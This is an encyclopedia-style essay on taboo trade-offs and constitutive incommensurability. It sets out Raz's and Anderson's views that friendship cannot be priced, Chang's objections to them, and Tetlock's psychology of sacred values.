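# Taboo trade-offs, protected values and constitutive incommensurability

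## Trade-offs people accept and trade-offs they refuse

A taboo trade-off is a choice that sets something a community holds sacred, such as a human life or the right to vote, against an ordinary good such as money. Many people refuse to make such exchanges, and the proposal alone often angers them. Since Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), moral philosophers have debated whether refusing to put a price on some goods is part of having them. Psychologists have measured the refusals and the anger since the 1990s. Both groups are responding to the view, common in economics and decision theory, that enough of any good can make up for the loss of any other.

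A trade-off means giving up some of one thing you value to get more of another. Most are unremarkable. A commuter accepts a longer journey for a better salary, for example, and nobody thinks less of her. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2001) imagines an exception, in which an eccentric billionaire seriously offers her a million dollars to end her close friendship with Eve. The money here stands for consumer purchases, such as a new car, a luxury cruise or a fine meal. If it would pay for an operation to save her mother's life, she would really be choosing between a friend and her mother's life, which is a different problem.

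The offer raises three easily confused questions: whether being a friend requires refusing it; whether a friendship and a million dollars are comparable, so that one could be better than the other; and whether it is wrong even to consider the offer. Chang asks only the first two. The third comes from psychology, where Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) predicted in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people would feel tainted by merely contemplating certain exchanges, including ones they go on to reject.

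Whether two options can be ranked is a separate question from whether it is wrong to weigh them against each other. Someone may believe that friendship is plainly better than a million dollars and still think that a person who spends an evening considering whether to give up a friend for that sum has wronged the friend. A graduate may be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, yet nobody takes offence when she compares the salaries.

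Chang finds it natural to settle whether friendship and money are comparable before asking what friends must do. If the two are comparable, it would be odd for friendship to require people to behave as if they were not. Raz and Elizabeth Anderson, the philosophers she is answering, reverse the order and hold that the attitudes that make someone a friend determine whether the goods are comparable. Their thesis, called constitutive incommensurability, is that refusing to compare a good with money is part of what it is to have or respect that good.

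### Incommensurable and incomparable

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common unit of measurement. They are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equal. Raz treats the two words as synonyms, so when he writes that friendship and money are incommensurable, he means that they are incomparable. Usage is still unsettled, but Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, gives good reasons for distinguishing the words, chiefly that values with no common unit may still be comparable.

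Two things can lack a common measure and still be ranked. In the original case of incommensurability, from Greek mathematics, no length, however small, goes a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, yet the diagonal is clearly longer.

Values can sometimes be ranked even when no common unit measures them. A cardinal scale, such as a yardstick or a thermometer, gives the size of a difference in units, while an ordinal ranking gives only the order. If no cardinal scale covers both fairness and pleasure, nobody can truthfully say that the fairness of a progressive tax is worth three times the pleasure of a slice of blueberry pie, but the fairness may still matter more. Similarly, one can know that a close friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum without having a unit for measuring both.

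The weak thesis of incommensurability is that no single unit measures every value, and the strong thesis is that no two values share a unit. Chang points out that the weak thesis is enough to create a problem for cost–benefit analysis, which evaluates policies by expressing their gains and losses in money. If some values have no price, a sum of prices omits or misstates them.

Things must also be compared in some particular respect. Two careers may be incomparable in terms of well-being but easy to rank by financial security. A million dollars is clearly more useful than the friendship with Eve for paying off a mortgage. The argument over the billionaire's offer is about how much the friendship is worth in itself, compared with the things the money would buy.

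### The small-improvement test

The usual way to show that two options are incomparable, rather than equally good, is the small-improvement test. In Raz's standard example, a person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it better than the musical one. But a small raise does not seem to settle the choice, and if it does not, the careers were not equal to begin with.

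Suppose neither of two options, A and B, is better than the other, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If A and B were equal, A+ would be better than B, just as adding a cent to one of two ten-dollar notes makes that side worth more. So if A+ is not better than B, A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal to it.

The argument is valid, so critics dispute the judgements it relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the main replies. One career may be better without the chooser knowing which, in which case a small raise would leave her as unsure as before. Or "better than" may be vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even when we know exactly how many hairs they have. John Broome and others hold that choices like the one between law and music are borderline cases of this kind. On their view, it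 is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, whereas if the two careers were incomparable, it would be false.

Chang accepts the test but thinks it leaves room for a fourth relation, being on a par. In her view, this relation holds between things that are comparable but too different to be exactly equal, as Mozart and Michelangelo are in creativity.

The choice among these readings matters because it bears on whether people can justify what they choose. Chang holds that a choice between truly incomparable options cannot be justified, since nothing about their relative merits could support it, but that choosing either option may be justified if the two are on a par. Others, following the economist Amartya Sen, require only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, a standard that incomparable options meet.

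The test works only where neither option already looks better, and Chang and Raz disagree about whether that is true of friendship and money. A friend who turns down the billionaire's million dollars will presumably turn down a million and one, but this is no evidence of incomparability, because the friend would do the same if the friendship were simply far better than the money. The billionaire's offer also differs from the choice of career, which a large enough raise would settle for many people. Those who reject the billionaire's offer often insist that no amount would be enough.

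### One value or many

Value monism is the view that there is only one ultimate value, such as pleasure or well-being, and that friendship, knowledge and the rest are good because they contribute to it. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism is the standard example. Value pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate values, which do not reduce to one another or to some further value. According to Chang, most philosophers find monism implausible but have made little progress on the prior question of what makes something one value or two.

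People weigh beauty against cost whenever they choose a building design, without supposing that beauty is a kind of saving. Rational choice between many values can still seem impossible, because of the assumption that two considerations can be weighed only if they have some third thing in common. Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), called this assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless".

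Some options that serve different values are also easy to rank. If one flat is both prettier and cheaper than another, it is better overall, and we can see this without an exchange rate between beauty and money. A distinguished career in music is better than a miserable one in law, even if the legal career does a little more to protect other people's rights. Pluralism is a claim about how many basic values there are, and it doesn't determine how options that serve those values compare.

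Pluralists need to explain how to weigh two options when neither is better on every count. Many appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the good judgement of an experienced and virtuous person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the fair objection that, without more detail, this looks like a kind of magical vision. Still, this gap in the explanation doesn't prove that comparison fails.

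Monism also does not guarantee that values can be compared. Even if pleasure is the only thing of value, the sharp rush of hearing welcome news and the long, lazy pleasure of an afternoon on the beach may differ in kind as well as in amount. If they do, a monist may have as much trouble ranking them as anyone else.

### Sacred and secular values

None of this explains the anger, because people find many comparisons difficult without finding them offensive. Tetlock and colleagues observe that comparing apples and oranges is hard, but shoppers do it in the supermarket without shame. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin's *What's bad is easy* likewise sets out to distinguish taboo choices from those that are merely difficult or confusing.

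Tetlock's explanation begins with sacred values, which a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" and therefore as beyond comparison or exchange with ordinary goods. Secular values are ordinary goods, such as money or convenience, that people exchange freely. Sacred values need not be religious. Tetlock and colleagues include a fundamentalist's faith in God, but also a social democrat's commitment to racial equality and a libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy. The definition describes how a community treats a value, not whether the value really has infinite worth, and communities differ. Committed free-market libertarians, for example, would permit sales that most liberals and conservatives want to ban.

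Tetlock sorts trade-offs into three kinds, according to whether the values involved are sacred or secular. A routine trade-off is between two secular values, as when someone pays a cleaner to have more free time. A taboo trade-off is between a sacred value and a secular one, as when a voter considers selling their vote. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred values, as when a hospital must decide which of two dying children gets its only donor liver.

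Whether a trade-off is taboo does not depend on how hard the choice is. Selling a vote is a taboo trade-off even for a voter who refuses at once. The case of the two children is agonising but not taboo, and most people would want a doctor to think about it for a long time. In Tetlock's view, the comparison itself causes offence in a taboo trade-off, because putting a price on a friend or a child suggests that one has not understood what being a friend or a parent involves. He openly borrows this idea from Raz and turns a philosophical thesis about value into a prediction about how people will react.

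### Absolute in words and absolute in choices

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that a community may declare a value infinitely important and then act as if it were not. In economics, such a declaration is called an expressed preference, meaning what people say they want. It may differ from their revealed preference, which is what their choices imply.

People often accept a trade-off in one form that they refuse in another. Chang notes that many people would refuse any amount of cash to let someone die, but would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Most would not take a lump sum for exposure to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job with the same exposure. Her most telling example is an emergency-room doctor who could usefully work twenty hours a day but works sixteen. She spends some of the remaining hours eating good meals when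 she might have saved more patients, yet hardly anyone thinks she has misjudged the value of life.

If life had lexical priority over comfort, so that any amount of life outranked every amount of comfort, the doctor would have no excuse. Neither would anyone who drives to a restaurant, since the drive carries a small risk of killing somebody. Almost no one, then, acts as if human life had infinite weight against everything else. People who declare that it does may still be sincere. The doctor does not sell a patient's life for a dinner, and someone who refuses to sell sacred things directly but accepts indirect risks to them may be following a consistent rule, though not the one she states.

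How a trade-off is described also affects whether people accept it. In his 2003 research summary, *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock reported that people respond to taboo trade-offs with outrage, but often acquiesce when someone redescribes the same exchange as routine or tragic. This makes it hard to infer a fixed weight for each value from people's behaviour, because the weights seem to change with the description.

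Anyone who decides on behalf of others faces these problems. An official with a limited budget might try to solve them by putting every good on one scale, perhaps with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Aristotle denied that money measures all values but hinted that a currency could do so well enough for practical purposes. However, a single scale may imply exchange rates where none exist, or rank options that have no ranking. If Raz and Anderson are right, giving friendship a price at all would also misrepresent it. Even an official who avoided all these mistakes and chose what most people would have chosen could appal them by having made the calculation. Assessing a decision-maker that puts everything on one scale therefore requires finding out both what it would get wrong about the things people value and how those people would see the decision-maker.

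## Raz on friendship and the refusal to price it

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) was a philosopher of law and politics who taught at Oxford for three decades. In the memoir *Joseph Raz*, his colleague Finnis (2025) calls *The Morality of Freedom* Raz's most substantial monograph. It is a book of political theory, and its argument about friendship and money takes up about a dozen pages.

Raz observes that most people refuse if someone offers them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and are indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. They respond in the same way to an offer for a friendship. He thinks that a person who lacked these responses could not have friends, only relationships of some other kind.

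Raz explains this by appealing to social conventions, the shared beliefs, stories and customs about how friends treat one another that make friendship what it is. Chang illustrates the point with a depressed friend. Under the conventions, you may listen to her or take her to a concert, but if you use her low mood to extract a favour, you are not responding as a friend. According to Raz, the same conventions require friends to refuse money for the friendship and to resent the offer.

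The conventions also give these responses a meaning. Burning a flag symbolises anger at a country's policies, but someone who didn't know the custom would see only burning cloth. Similarly, refusing money in exchange for a friend symbolises respect for the friendship and rejection of the idea that it has a price. What must the person refusing believe about friendship and money for her refusal to have this meaning?

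Chang reconstructs Raz's answer as an argument by elimination. If a friend thought the friendship worth less than the money, she could hardly express a high regard for it by refusing the money. If she thought the two equally good, her refusal would show no more regard for the friendship than for the money. Raz also rejects the belief that the friendship is better, because people who think one thing better than another should be willing to give up the worse to get the better. If friendship were simply better than money, they would be glad to buy friends, and would gladly pay $99.99 for Eve's friendship. Yet people seem no more willing to buy a friend than to sell one. Raz concludes that the friend must believe that friendship and money are incomparable, and that only people who believe this are capable of having friends.

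### Cash and the job in another city

Many people take a better-paid job far away, knowing they will lose a friend, and nobody is indignant. Like someone paid to end a friendship, they end up with more money and fewer friends, so Raz has to explain why their choice is acceptable.

Raz answers that the two acts mean different things. Work and friendship are both parts of a life, and people may strike their own balance between them. Someone who takes cash for never seeing a friend again has sold the friendship, while someone who moves for a job has only given friendship less room than she might have. Raz does not excuse every indirect exchange, because he thinks some balances between work and friendship also show a lack of loyalty.

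In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) tests this distinction with a job that offers almost nothing except money. Someone will pay her a million dollars to chop down weeds in the Australian outback. The work is neither pleasant nor painful, it teaches her nothing of use, and she knows that going will end her closeness with Eve. She thinks most people would see nothing wrong with her comparing the merits of going and staying, so it is hard to say why she may consider this job but not the billionaire's offer. The billionaire's offer might hurt Eve more, but Chang replies that this can explain the difference only if Eve's reaction is justified. She concludes that no norm forbids comparing a friendship with money in either case. There may still be a norm against making the exchange, and she thinks taking the weed-chopping job would break it.

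Raz has a good reply. If conventions give acts their meaning, two acts with the same results can mean different things, and Eve can be right to resent only one of them. A guest who slips away early from a party and a guest who announces that he is bored and leaves deprive the host of the same company, but only the second insults her. But this reply makes the insult depend on local custom, so Eve would have no reason to mind in a society where people traded such offers as a standing joke.

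### Preferring money without making a mistake

Raz does not think everyone ought to have friends. People who say that money is more important to them than friends are, in his words, "neither mistaken nor do they commit a wrong". They are incapable of having friends, and as long as they realise this, they have made no error. Their lives are poorer in some ways and richer in others, like the life of someone who neglects a musical gift to pursue something else. This gives Raz another reason to deny that friendship is better than money. If it were better, he argues, people who chose money would be acting against reason, and on reflection most of us do not see them that way.

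Comparability therefore varies from person to person. Friendship and money are incomparable for people who have friends, but may be comparable for people who do not. On Raz's view, there is no neutral standpoint from which one of these groups is right. Chang considers this much weaker than incomparability as philosophers usually understand it, because it does not hold for everyone who thinks rationally about the two goods.

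The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more sympathetic. If choosing money over companionship is not against reason, there is no general way to resolve a conflict between them, so the two are incommensurable in a basic sense. Raz is also not a relativist about value in general. Floyd (2016) explains in *Raz on practical reason and political morality* that Raz thinks social practices can create new values, such as the value of playing chess, but that anyone can understand these as forms of universal values, such as ingenuity or pleasure. A person who chooses money can therefore still understand what is good about friendship.

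Chang also argues that choosing money over friendship is sometimes a mistake. Someone who has the necessities of life but no friends or luxuries, and an equal chance of acquiring either, should try to make friends. An onlooker who said "to each his own" would not have understood what friendship is worth. Choosing friendship can also be a mistake, since someone with a loving family and as many close friends as she has time for might do better to pursue some material comforts. These examples are convincing, and they show that whether it is a mistake to prefer money depends on what else a person has.

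Friendship and money could be comparable even if people who choose money make no mistake. Raz says the judgement that they are incomparable holds only from the point of view of people who take part in friendship. He could say the same of the judgement that friendship is better, which would then not imply that people who don't take part in friendship are wrong to choose money.

### Whether friends need the belief

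If Raz is right, judging that your friendship with Eve is worth more than a dollar disqualifies you from being her friend. Chang finds that hard to believe, and suggests that a genuine friend would have to make that judgement.

Raz's thesis could be defended as a claim about friendship and money in general, but that would not explain his own case, in which the billionaire offers a particular sum for a particular friend. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, accepts that two abstract values may be incomparable even though some instances of them are easy to rank. Happiness might be incomparable with the pleasure of eating and drinking, yet the happiness of achieving a lifelong goal contributes more to a good life than a lukewarm cup of coffee. So a claim about abstract values does not show that this friend and this sum cannot be compared.

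It is also odd to make having friends depend on a philosophical opinion. Many people have never asked whether friendship is comparable with money. If one of them considered the question and decided that it is, it would be absurd to tell her that all her friendships had really been something else. Chang contrasts this with being willing to give up a friend for a dollar, which would show that she does not know what it is to be a friend.

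Raz can reply that he does not mean a philosophical theory. He describes the belief as an attitude, analogous to respect for another person, and people can respect each other without a theory of respect. This reply fairly represents what he intended, but it makes the belief hard to distinguish from the refusal and indignation it was supposed to explain.

### Why incomparability favours neither side

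Incomparability is symmetric, so if friendship is incomparable with money, money is equally incomparable with friendship. Chang asks how believing the two are incomparable could express a high regard for friendship in particular. Someone can find a career in law incomparable with a career in music, or chocolate mousse incomparable with cheese and crackers, without showing special reverence for either option.

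She suspects that Raz's argument depends on an ambiguity. People also call something incomparable when they mean that it is far better than the rest, as a critic might say of Maurizio Pollini's performance of Chopin's Preludes. Calling friendship incomparable in this sense expresses high regard for it, but does so by ranking it above other things. Similarly, the claim that friendship has no price can mean that friendship is worth far more than money, or that no relation of value holds between them, and only the first meaning is plainly a compliment.

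Raz might appeal to convention again. A wedding ring symbolises fidelity without resembling it. Perhaps a society could likewise treat the judgement that friendship and money are incomparable as a mark of respect, even if the same judgement about two careers has no such meaning. Such a convention is possible, but a defender of Raz would have to show that we have it. Most people who say that no money could buy their friend seem to mean that the friend matters more than money.

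### Buying friends

Raz infers from people's unwillingness to buy friends that they do not believe friendship is better than money. Chang explains this unwillingness more simply: nobody can buy a friend. Friendship develops through real care for another person, which money does not produce. But people can and often do buy the conditions in which friendship may develop. A lonely person might pay to join a choir, for example, and nobody would think less of her for it.

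Chang removes the practical obstacle by imagining a bargain in which God takes her yacht and alters the past so that she and another person have a history as friends. She thinks a lonely person with plenty of possessions should be willing to accept. She would also give up her toaster oven to save a human life, which shows that people will trade ordinary goods directly for some of the things they value most.

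Raz could describe the choir fee as an indirect exchange, which his account allows. But the bargain with God is direct, and if a lonely person would rightly accept it, people are not equally opposed to buying and selling friends. In that case, they may after all believe that friendship is better than money. Raz concedes that someone who ranks the two could refuse to trade in either direction if she counts avoiding the exchange itself as a good. He objects only that people do not actually value their friends this way.

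### Emphatically better

Chang's own account starts from the idea that friendship is a higher good than money. Philosophers usually take this to mean that any friendship, however slight, is better than any amount of money. She thinks this is too strong, and gives the example of a distant friendship with the local butcher. They ask after each other's children and have a slightly forced chat about the weather and politics. It is still a friendship, and having it is better than not having it, but it is not better than a million dollars' worth of other goods. She also doubts that three seconds of human life are better than a lifetime of good food.

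She therefore compares particular things instead of kinds of thing. One thing is emphatically better than another if it is better and would still be better however much more of the other kind of good someone added. In the billionaire's offer, Chang chooses between a package with her present savings and her friendship with Eve, and a package with an extra million dollars and no friendship. If the package with Eve is better, and no further sum would change that, the friendship is emphatically better than the million. The friendship with the butcher fails this test because the package with the million is already at least as good. Friendship is a higher kind of good than money because some friendships pass the test, even though others fail.

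This explains much of what Raz noticed. Eve's friend can say that the friendship is worth more than a dollar and still refuse a billion. Her belief that the friendship is emphatically better than money expresses a special regard for Eve, because being emphatically better is not a symmetric relation. And if someone could sell a close friendship, a lonely person would have good reason to buy it.

The account has an awkward consequence, however. Imagine a long series of friendships, from the butcher to Eve, each only slightly closer than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a friendship that some amount of money could at least match must be followed immediately by one that no amount could beat. Such a large effect from such a small difference in closeness is surprising. Chang might reply that the exact place where this happens is vague, but the change would still be large.

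It is also unclear whether the ranking explains the indignation, as Chang suggests it could. A devoted teacher may rank teaching above any salary a bank could pay her and turn down every offer, but she isn't insulted when a recruiter calls. If the billionaire's offer is insulting, something other than the ranking must make it so, and Raz's account of what direct exchanges mean is a plausible explanation.

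### Refusing to count the money

Raz's concept of an exclusionary reason, which he spent much of his career developing, may serve him better than incomparability. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, defines an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act for certain reasons. Suppose you have promised to help someone move house, and then a friend invites you to a party. On Raz's view, the promise gives you both a reason to help and a reason not to decide based on how much fun the party would be. If you had only been asked to help, you would have a reason to do so, but you could still weigh it against the party.

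The legal scholar Richard Warner reads Raz as arguing that being Eve's friend gives you a reason not to treat the billionaire's money as a reason for leaving her. Similarly, an honest judge excludes a bribe from consideration rather than weighing it against the merits of the case and finding it too small.

Most of Chang's objections do not apply to this version of the argument. Someone who refuses to count the money may believe that Eve is worth more than a dollar, or may have no opinion. Friendship rules out money as a reason for ending it. This exclusion is one-sided, since money does not rule out any reasons. It also applies only to people who already have the friend, so a lonely person may spend any amount trying to find one. This version makes better sense of Raz's claim that people who prefer money are not mistaken, because they resemble people who have made no promise and so have none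 to keep.

In *Does incommensurability matter?*, Warner applies the idea to public policy. He imagines a form of industrial pollution that would greatly help economic development but put a small amount of lead in the drinking water. As a result, one infant in every thousand in one fairly small residential area would be mentally disabled. Warner asks whether a society wants its willingness to disable infants for economic gain to be part of its identity, rather than making the natural comparison between the economic benefits and the harm to the infants. He denies that this concern is simply one more reason to weigh with the others.

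Cho and Warner (2016) bring out a problem with this reading in *Comparison Excluding Commitments*. They distinguish cases in which there is no suitable scale for a comparison from cases in which a commitment blocks the comparison, even if a scale exists. If friendship is an example of the second, the friend's refusal is not evidence for what Raz wanted to show, that friendship and money are incomparable. This reading also fits Raz's text poorly, since he writes of a belief about the value of the two goods. Chang has some sympathy for Warner's approach but thinks Raz had two separate ideas here.

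The exclusion must also have limits. It would be wrong to ignore the billionaire's money if it would pay for your mother's operation. You therefore have to find out what the money is for before you know whether to disregard it, so a good friend cannot refuse every offer without hearing it. You can find this out without weighing the money, just as a judge can check whether a gift is a bribe without being tempted by it.

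Moore raises a more general doubt about exclusionary reasons. He argues that deciding to do something cannot make it right if it was not right before. At most, we may have grounds to trust a decision made with a clear head over one we would make when tempted, and he suggests that promises and vows might work the same way. If refusing to price a friend were only a precaution like this, someone sure of her own judgement would have no reason to ignore the money. This seems wrong in Eve's case, because her friend is not ignoring the million dollars for fear of miscalculating.

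There is some evidence that people refuse by rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas, who asked people to choose between ordinary commodities, money, and things such as friendship that lose some of their value when traded. Participants tended to choose the last kind, and found the choice easiest when the alternative was money. Beattie and Barlas infer that they were following a rule rather than calculating. That would fit Warner's reading, but the results also fit Chang's view, since a choice is easy when one option is obviously far better. They fit less well with the idea that friendship and money are like careers in law and music, which people find hard to choose between.

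Baker (2008), in *What money can't buy*, defends Raz's insight without appealing to incomparability or exclusion. He argues that every comparison has a point, which supplies the standard for judging it. A friend may compare a friendship with money, but she must see the comparison as having a more general point than gaining money. By that standard, she may judge that she does better to forgo the money, however large the sum. Baker's version explains how a friend can refuse any offer after thinking it over, but it explains less well why she must refuse or why the offer should make her angry.

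### What follows from the refusal alone

If refusing money is part of being a friend but believing in incomparability is not, the consequences depend on how much a friend has to refuse. Raz sometimes says that only people who would not even consider exchanging a friendship for money can have friends. Chang points out in her thesis that this conflicts with his other requirement, that friends believe friendship and money are incomparable, since people normally judge two things incomparable only after considering how they compare.

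She also thinks the requirement is too strict. She imagines a friend she meets every day at the bus stop, where they show each other pictures of their children and discuss politics. She could consider giving up this friendship for a million dollars without showing that she is incapable of friendship. With Eve, even considering it might be a betrayal. But friendships survive betrayals, and some become deeper afterwards, so a friend who considers the offer may deserve blame and still be a friend.

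More plausibly, friends must refuse to make the exchange. Chang herself treats a willingness to give up a friend for a dollar as disqualifying. This preserves an important part of Raz's view. Some ways of acting are part of friendship itself, so a person who would sell any of her friends at the right price does not have friends in the full sense, however fond of them she is.

The refusal does not show that friendship and money are incomparable. Someone may refuse to consider an offer because she has promised not to, or because she has no time, and neither reason affects how the options compare. Chang thinks the refusal would not show incomparability even if friends owed it to each other to judge the two incomparable when such an offer came. A friend could make that judgement when the billionaire called and reach a different conclusion in a philosophy seminar. Raz would need a further premise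 to get from what friends must do to how friendship and money compare. He would need to assume, as Elizabeth Anderson argues, that facts about value are nothing more than facts about what people have reason to do and feel.

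## Anderson's expressive theory of rational choice

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, supplies the premise Raz needed. She holds that something is good if it is rational to value it, and that there is no further fact about its worth for our attitudes to match. On her view, a Cubist painting is beautiful because it makes sense to respond to it with awe and admiration. If she is right, what friends have reason to do and feel could settle how friendship compares with money. That answer would hold for everyone, whereas Raz's holds only for people who have friends.

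Philosophers had defined goodness in terms of attitudes long before Anderson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* names Franz Brentano and A. C. Ewing as early proponents. Brentano called the good that which is "worthy of love", and in 1948 Ewing discussed analysing it as the fitting object of a favourable attitude. Such a definition leaves open whether things merit different amounts of a single favourable attitude or many different favourable attitudes, and Anderson's theory depends on there being many.

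### Ways of valuing

People love their children, respect strangers, honour heroes, feel awe at a mountain range and use a toaster. According to Anderson, these attitudes differ in kind, so loving a child is not a stronger version of valuing a toaster. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), she and the legal scholar Richard Pildes restate the theory and describe an attitude towards a person as a set of dispositions to notice, feel, deliberate and act in certain ways. Loving parents notice how well their children are eating and what worries them. If a toddler pokes a key into an electrical socket, their alarm makes them see this as an urgent reason to step in.

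These dispositions belong together. In *Making Sense of Value*, Piper (1996) points out that parents who took pride in their children's achievements but did not care whether their children were in danger would not count as valuing them at all.

On this theory, people express an attitude by acting on the reasons it gives them. Anderson and Pildes illustrate this with three cases. One man doesn't visit his mother in hospital because he has a contagious illness. A second doesn't visit his mother in hospital because he would find the visit unpleasant. A third doesn't watch television because he would find that unpleasant. The second man is callous because he treats his own discomfort as a reason not to visit his sick mother, although neither staying away from the hospital nor avoiding unpleasantness is wrong in itself. Anderson therefore judges an act together with the reason for it.

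People can express an attitude without trying to communicate it. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal, although she hopes nobody notices them. People can also express attitudes they are unaware of having. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night to call a friend may mean no harm, but they are being inconsiderate because they ignore the neighbours' need for quiet. In Anderson's view, the meaning of an act is public. It depends on how the act fits with the community's other practices and history, and neither the person acting nor the person affected can settle it alone.

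### A mother's life and a friendship

Anderson opposes the view that a rational chooser ranks possible outcomes by how good they are and picks the act that leads to the best one. In *An Expressive Theory of Contract*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield describes the difference between this view and Anderson's as the difference between asking how much we value something and how we value it.

Anderson gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a concert early to meet a friend for a drink. If the music and the company are only sources of enjoyment, the concertgoer can ask which she would enjoy more. But if she admires the musician, she must also ask whether walking out is consistent with that admiration. The answer depends partly on the setting, since leaving early may make sense at an open-air festival but not in an elegant concert hall.

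Anderson's 1997 essay *Practical Reason and Incommensurable Goods* deals with a harder choice, between a mother's life and a friendship. For example, suppose your mother will die unless you stay home to nurse her through the winter, but a close friend will end the friendship if you miss the expedition you have planned together for years.

If you chose by outcomes, you would compare a future in which your mother is alive and the friendship is over with one in which the friendship survives and your mother is dead. You would estimate how good each future is, taking account of everyone affected, and choose the better one. If you decided to stay, it would be because the future in which your mother is alive contains more good.

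For Anderson, your mother is someone to love as a parent, and your friend is someone to love as a friend. You first ask what each kind of love gives you reason to do in these circumstances. Love for your mother makes the danger to her life an urgent reason to stay. Friendship gives you a reason to go on the expedition as planned, but friends do not normally owe it to each other to let a parent die for a trip. You then ask which choice would make sense for someone with both attitudes. It is hard to see how you could go and still love your mother, whereas you can stay and still care about your friend, especially if you explain and try to make up for it. So you stay, without having decided whether your mother's life is worth more than the friendship.

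Both methods give the same answer here, but they can give different answers when someone could have more of the same good. If the value of friends were an amount, dropping one friend to make two equally good ones would be an improvement. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could avoid this conclusion by counting the betrayal as a bad part of the outcome. Anderson can reply that we would have no reason to count the betrayal as bad unless we already thought we owed friends loyalty.

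### Weight and status

In the 1997 essay, Anderson says that calling something intrinsically valuable generally gives it "a status, not a weight". Weights can be added together, and the rational response to them is to get as much as possible. A status determines how you should treat the thing that has it. A judge, for example, owes each of two litigants a fair hearing, and she can give it without deciding which of them is worth more. Anderson calls the principles that go with status distributive, because they require us to give each good its due rather than produce the largest total.

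Anderson accepts that some goods, such as money, have weights. But she thinks Eve's friendship has no weight, and that it is therefore confused to ask whether it outweighs the billionaire's million dollars. Her objections to paid surrogacy and her doubts about cost–benefit analysis are based on the same distinction.

### When there is no point in comparing

Anderson relies on what she calls the "no good reasons" principle to argue that two goods are incomparable, since having different roles in deliberation is not enough to make them so. She holds that a judgement of value can be true or warranted only if it serves some practical function, such as guiding what people do or feel. If there is no good reason to compare the overall values of two goods, a judgement about which is better serves no such function, so it is neither true nor warranted, and the goods are incomparable.

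Anderson describes three kinds of case in which there may be no good reason to compare goods. Some comparisons are silly or boring, such as ranking seventh-rate artworks against eighth-rate ones. She imagines a Michelin guide to the ten billion greatest artworks of all time and says that only "philistines, snobs, and prigs" would want to compile it. In the second kind of case, such as choosing a dessert, it makes sense to follow a whim or a mood. In the third, the goods have such different roles in deliberation that she thinks comparing them directly is incoherent, as in the choice between a mother's life and a friendship.

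At the end of the essay, Anderson adds what she calls hierarchical incommensurability. People often say that friendship is a higher kind of good than money. Although this sounds like a comparison, Anderson takes them to be rejecting the language of "more" and "better" by insisting that friendship has "an incomparably higher value altogether". Unlike plain incomparability, this relation favours one side. It therefore avoids the objection that Raz's version shows no special regard for friendship, but it also comes very close to saying that friendship is better than money.

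### Chang's objections

Chang argues that nearly any comparison can be useful in some choice. The judge of a youth art contest may have to choose between a piece of doggerel and some subway graffiti. A charity may have to choose between funding a performance of a Bach concerto and an exhibition of a Picasso nude. Artistic merit is relevant to both decisions, though other things matter too. Chang thinks Anderson overlooks such uses by assuming that a comparison has a point only if it settles the choice by itself. If every comparison has some possible use, the "no good reasons" principle never shows that two goods are incomparable.

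Anderson could reply that only actual uses count. But suppose a library holds two forgotten poems that nobody has reason to compare. By her principle, neither is better. Then the library catches fire, and a librarian with time to save only one needs to know which is better. It would be very odd if the fire had made one poem better than the other. To avoid this result, Anderson would have to count possible uses too, and then Chang's objection applies.

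The contest and charity examples undermine Anderson's argument for incomparability, but they do not show that the artworks can be compared. Chang says that Anderson must now accept that they can. However, a good reason to look for a ranking does not guarantee that there is one, as the choice between law and music suggests.

The dessert example is weaker still. Someone may be free to choose between chocolate cake and passion fruit mousse on a whim and still have a good reason to compare their nutritional value. If reason required her to choose on a whim, she would not be free to choose as she liked. Chang adds that incomparability matters mainly in choices that people must make for reasons, so showing that it occurs in choices that can be left to whim would achieve little.

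Her reply about the mother and the friend is the most important. She argues that Anderson has attached several claims to the idea of comparison that it does not require. Goods can be comparable without sharing a unit, as the example of the friendship and the stick of bubble gum showed. Two things can also differ in a single value by quality as well as by amount. A Monet has more aesthetic merit than a child's finger painting, but its merit is also of a different quality. Comparing options does not commit anyone to maximising, since a person may rank them and then choose one that is merely good enough. It does not commit anyone to consequentialism either, because one act may be better than another as a way of doing one's duty, whatever its results.

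This last point applies to the winter with your mother. Both loves give you reasons, and you cannot act on all of them. In deciding to stay, you judge that your mother's claim on you is stronger than your friend's, which compares the claims without ranking the two people. Anderson can accept this, since her objection is to putting the mother and the friend on a common scale. But if the claims are comparable, the difference between status and weight does not show that nothing involving status can be compared. Chang finds the distinction interesting as a thesis about practical reason and denies only that it shows incomparability. It is still a plausible account of what a good daughter or friend thinks about when she chooses.

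### Which norms deserve expression

Anderson thinks people need social norms to express their attitudes, because the meaning of an act is public. Nobody can honour a guest, for example, unless some gestures count as honouring. But communities have had contemptible norms. In a racist society, a person who follows local customs may express exactly the attitudes his neighbours think fitting.

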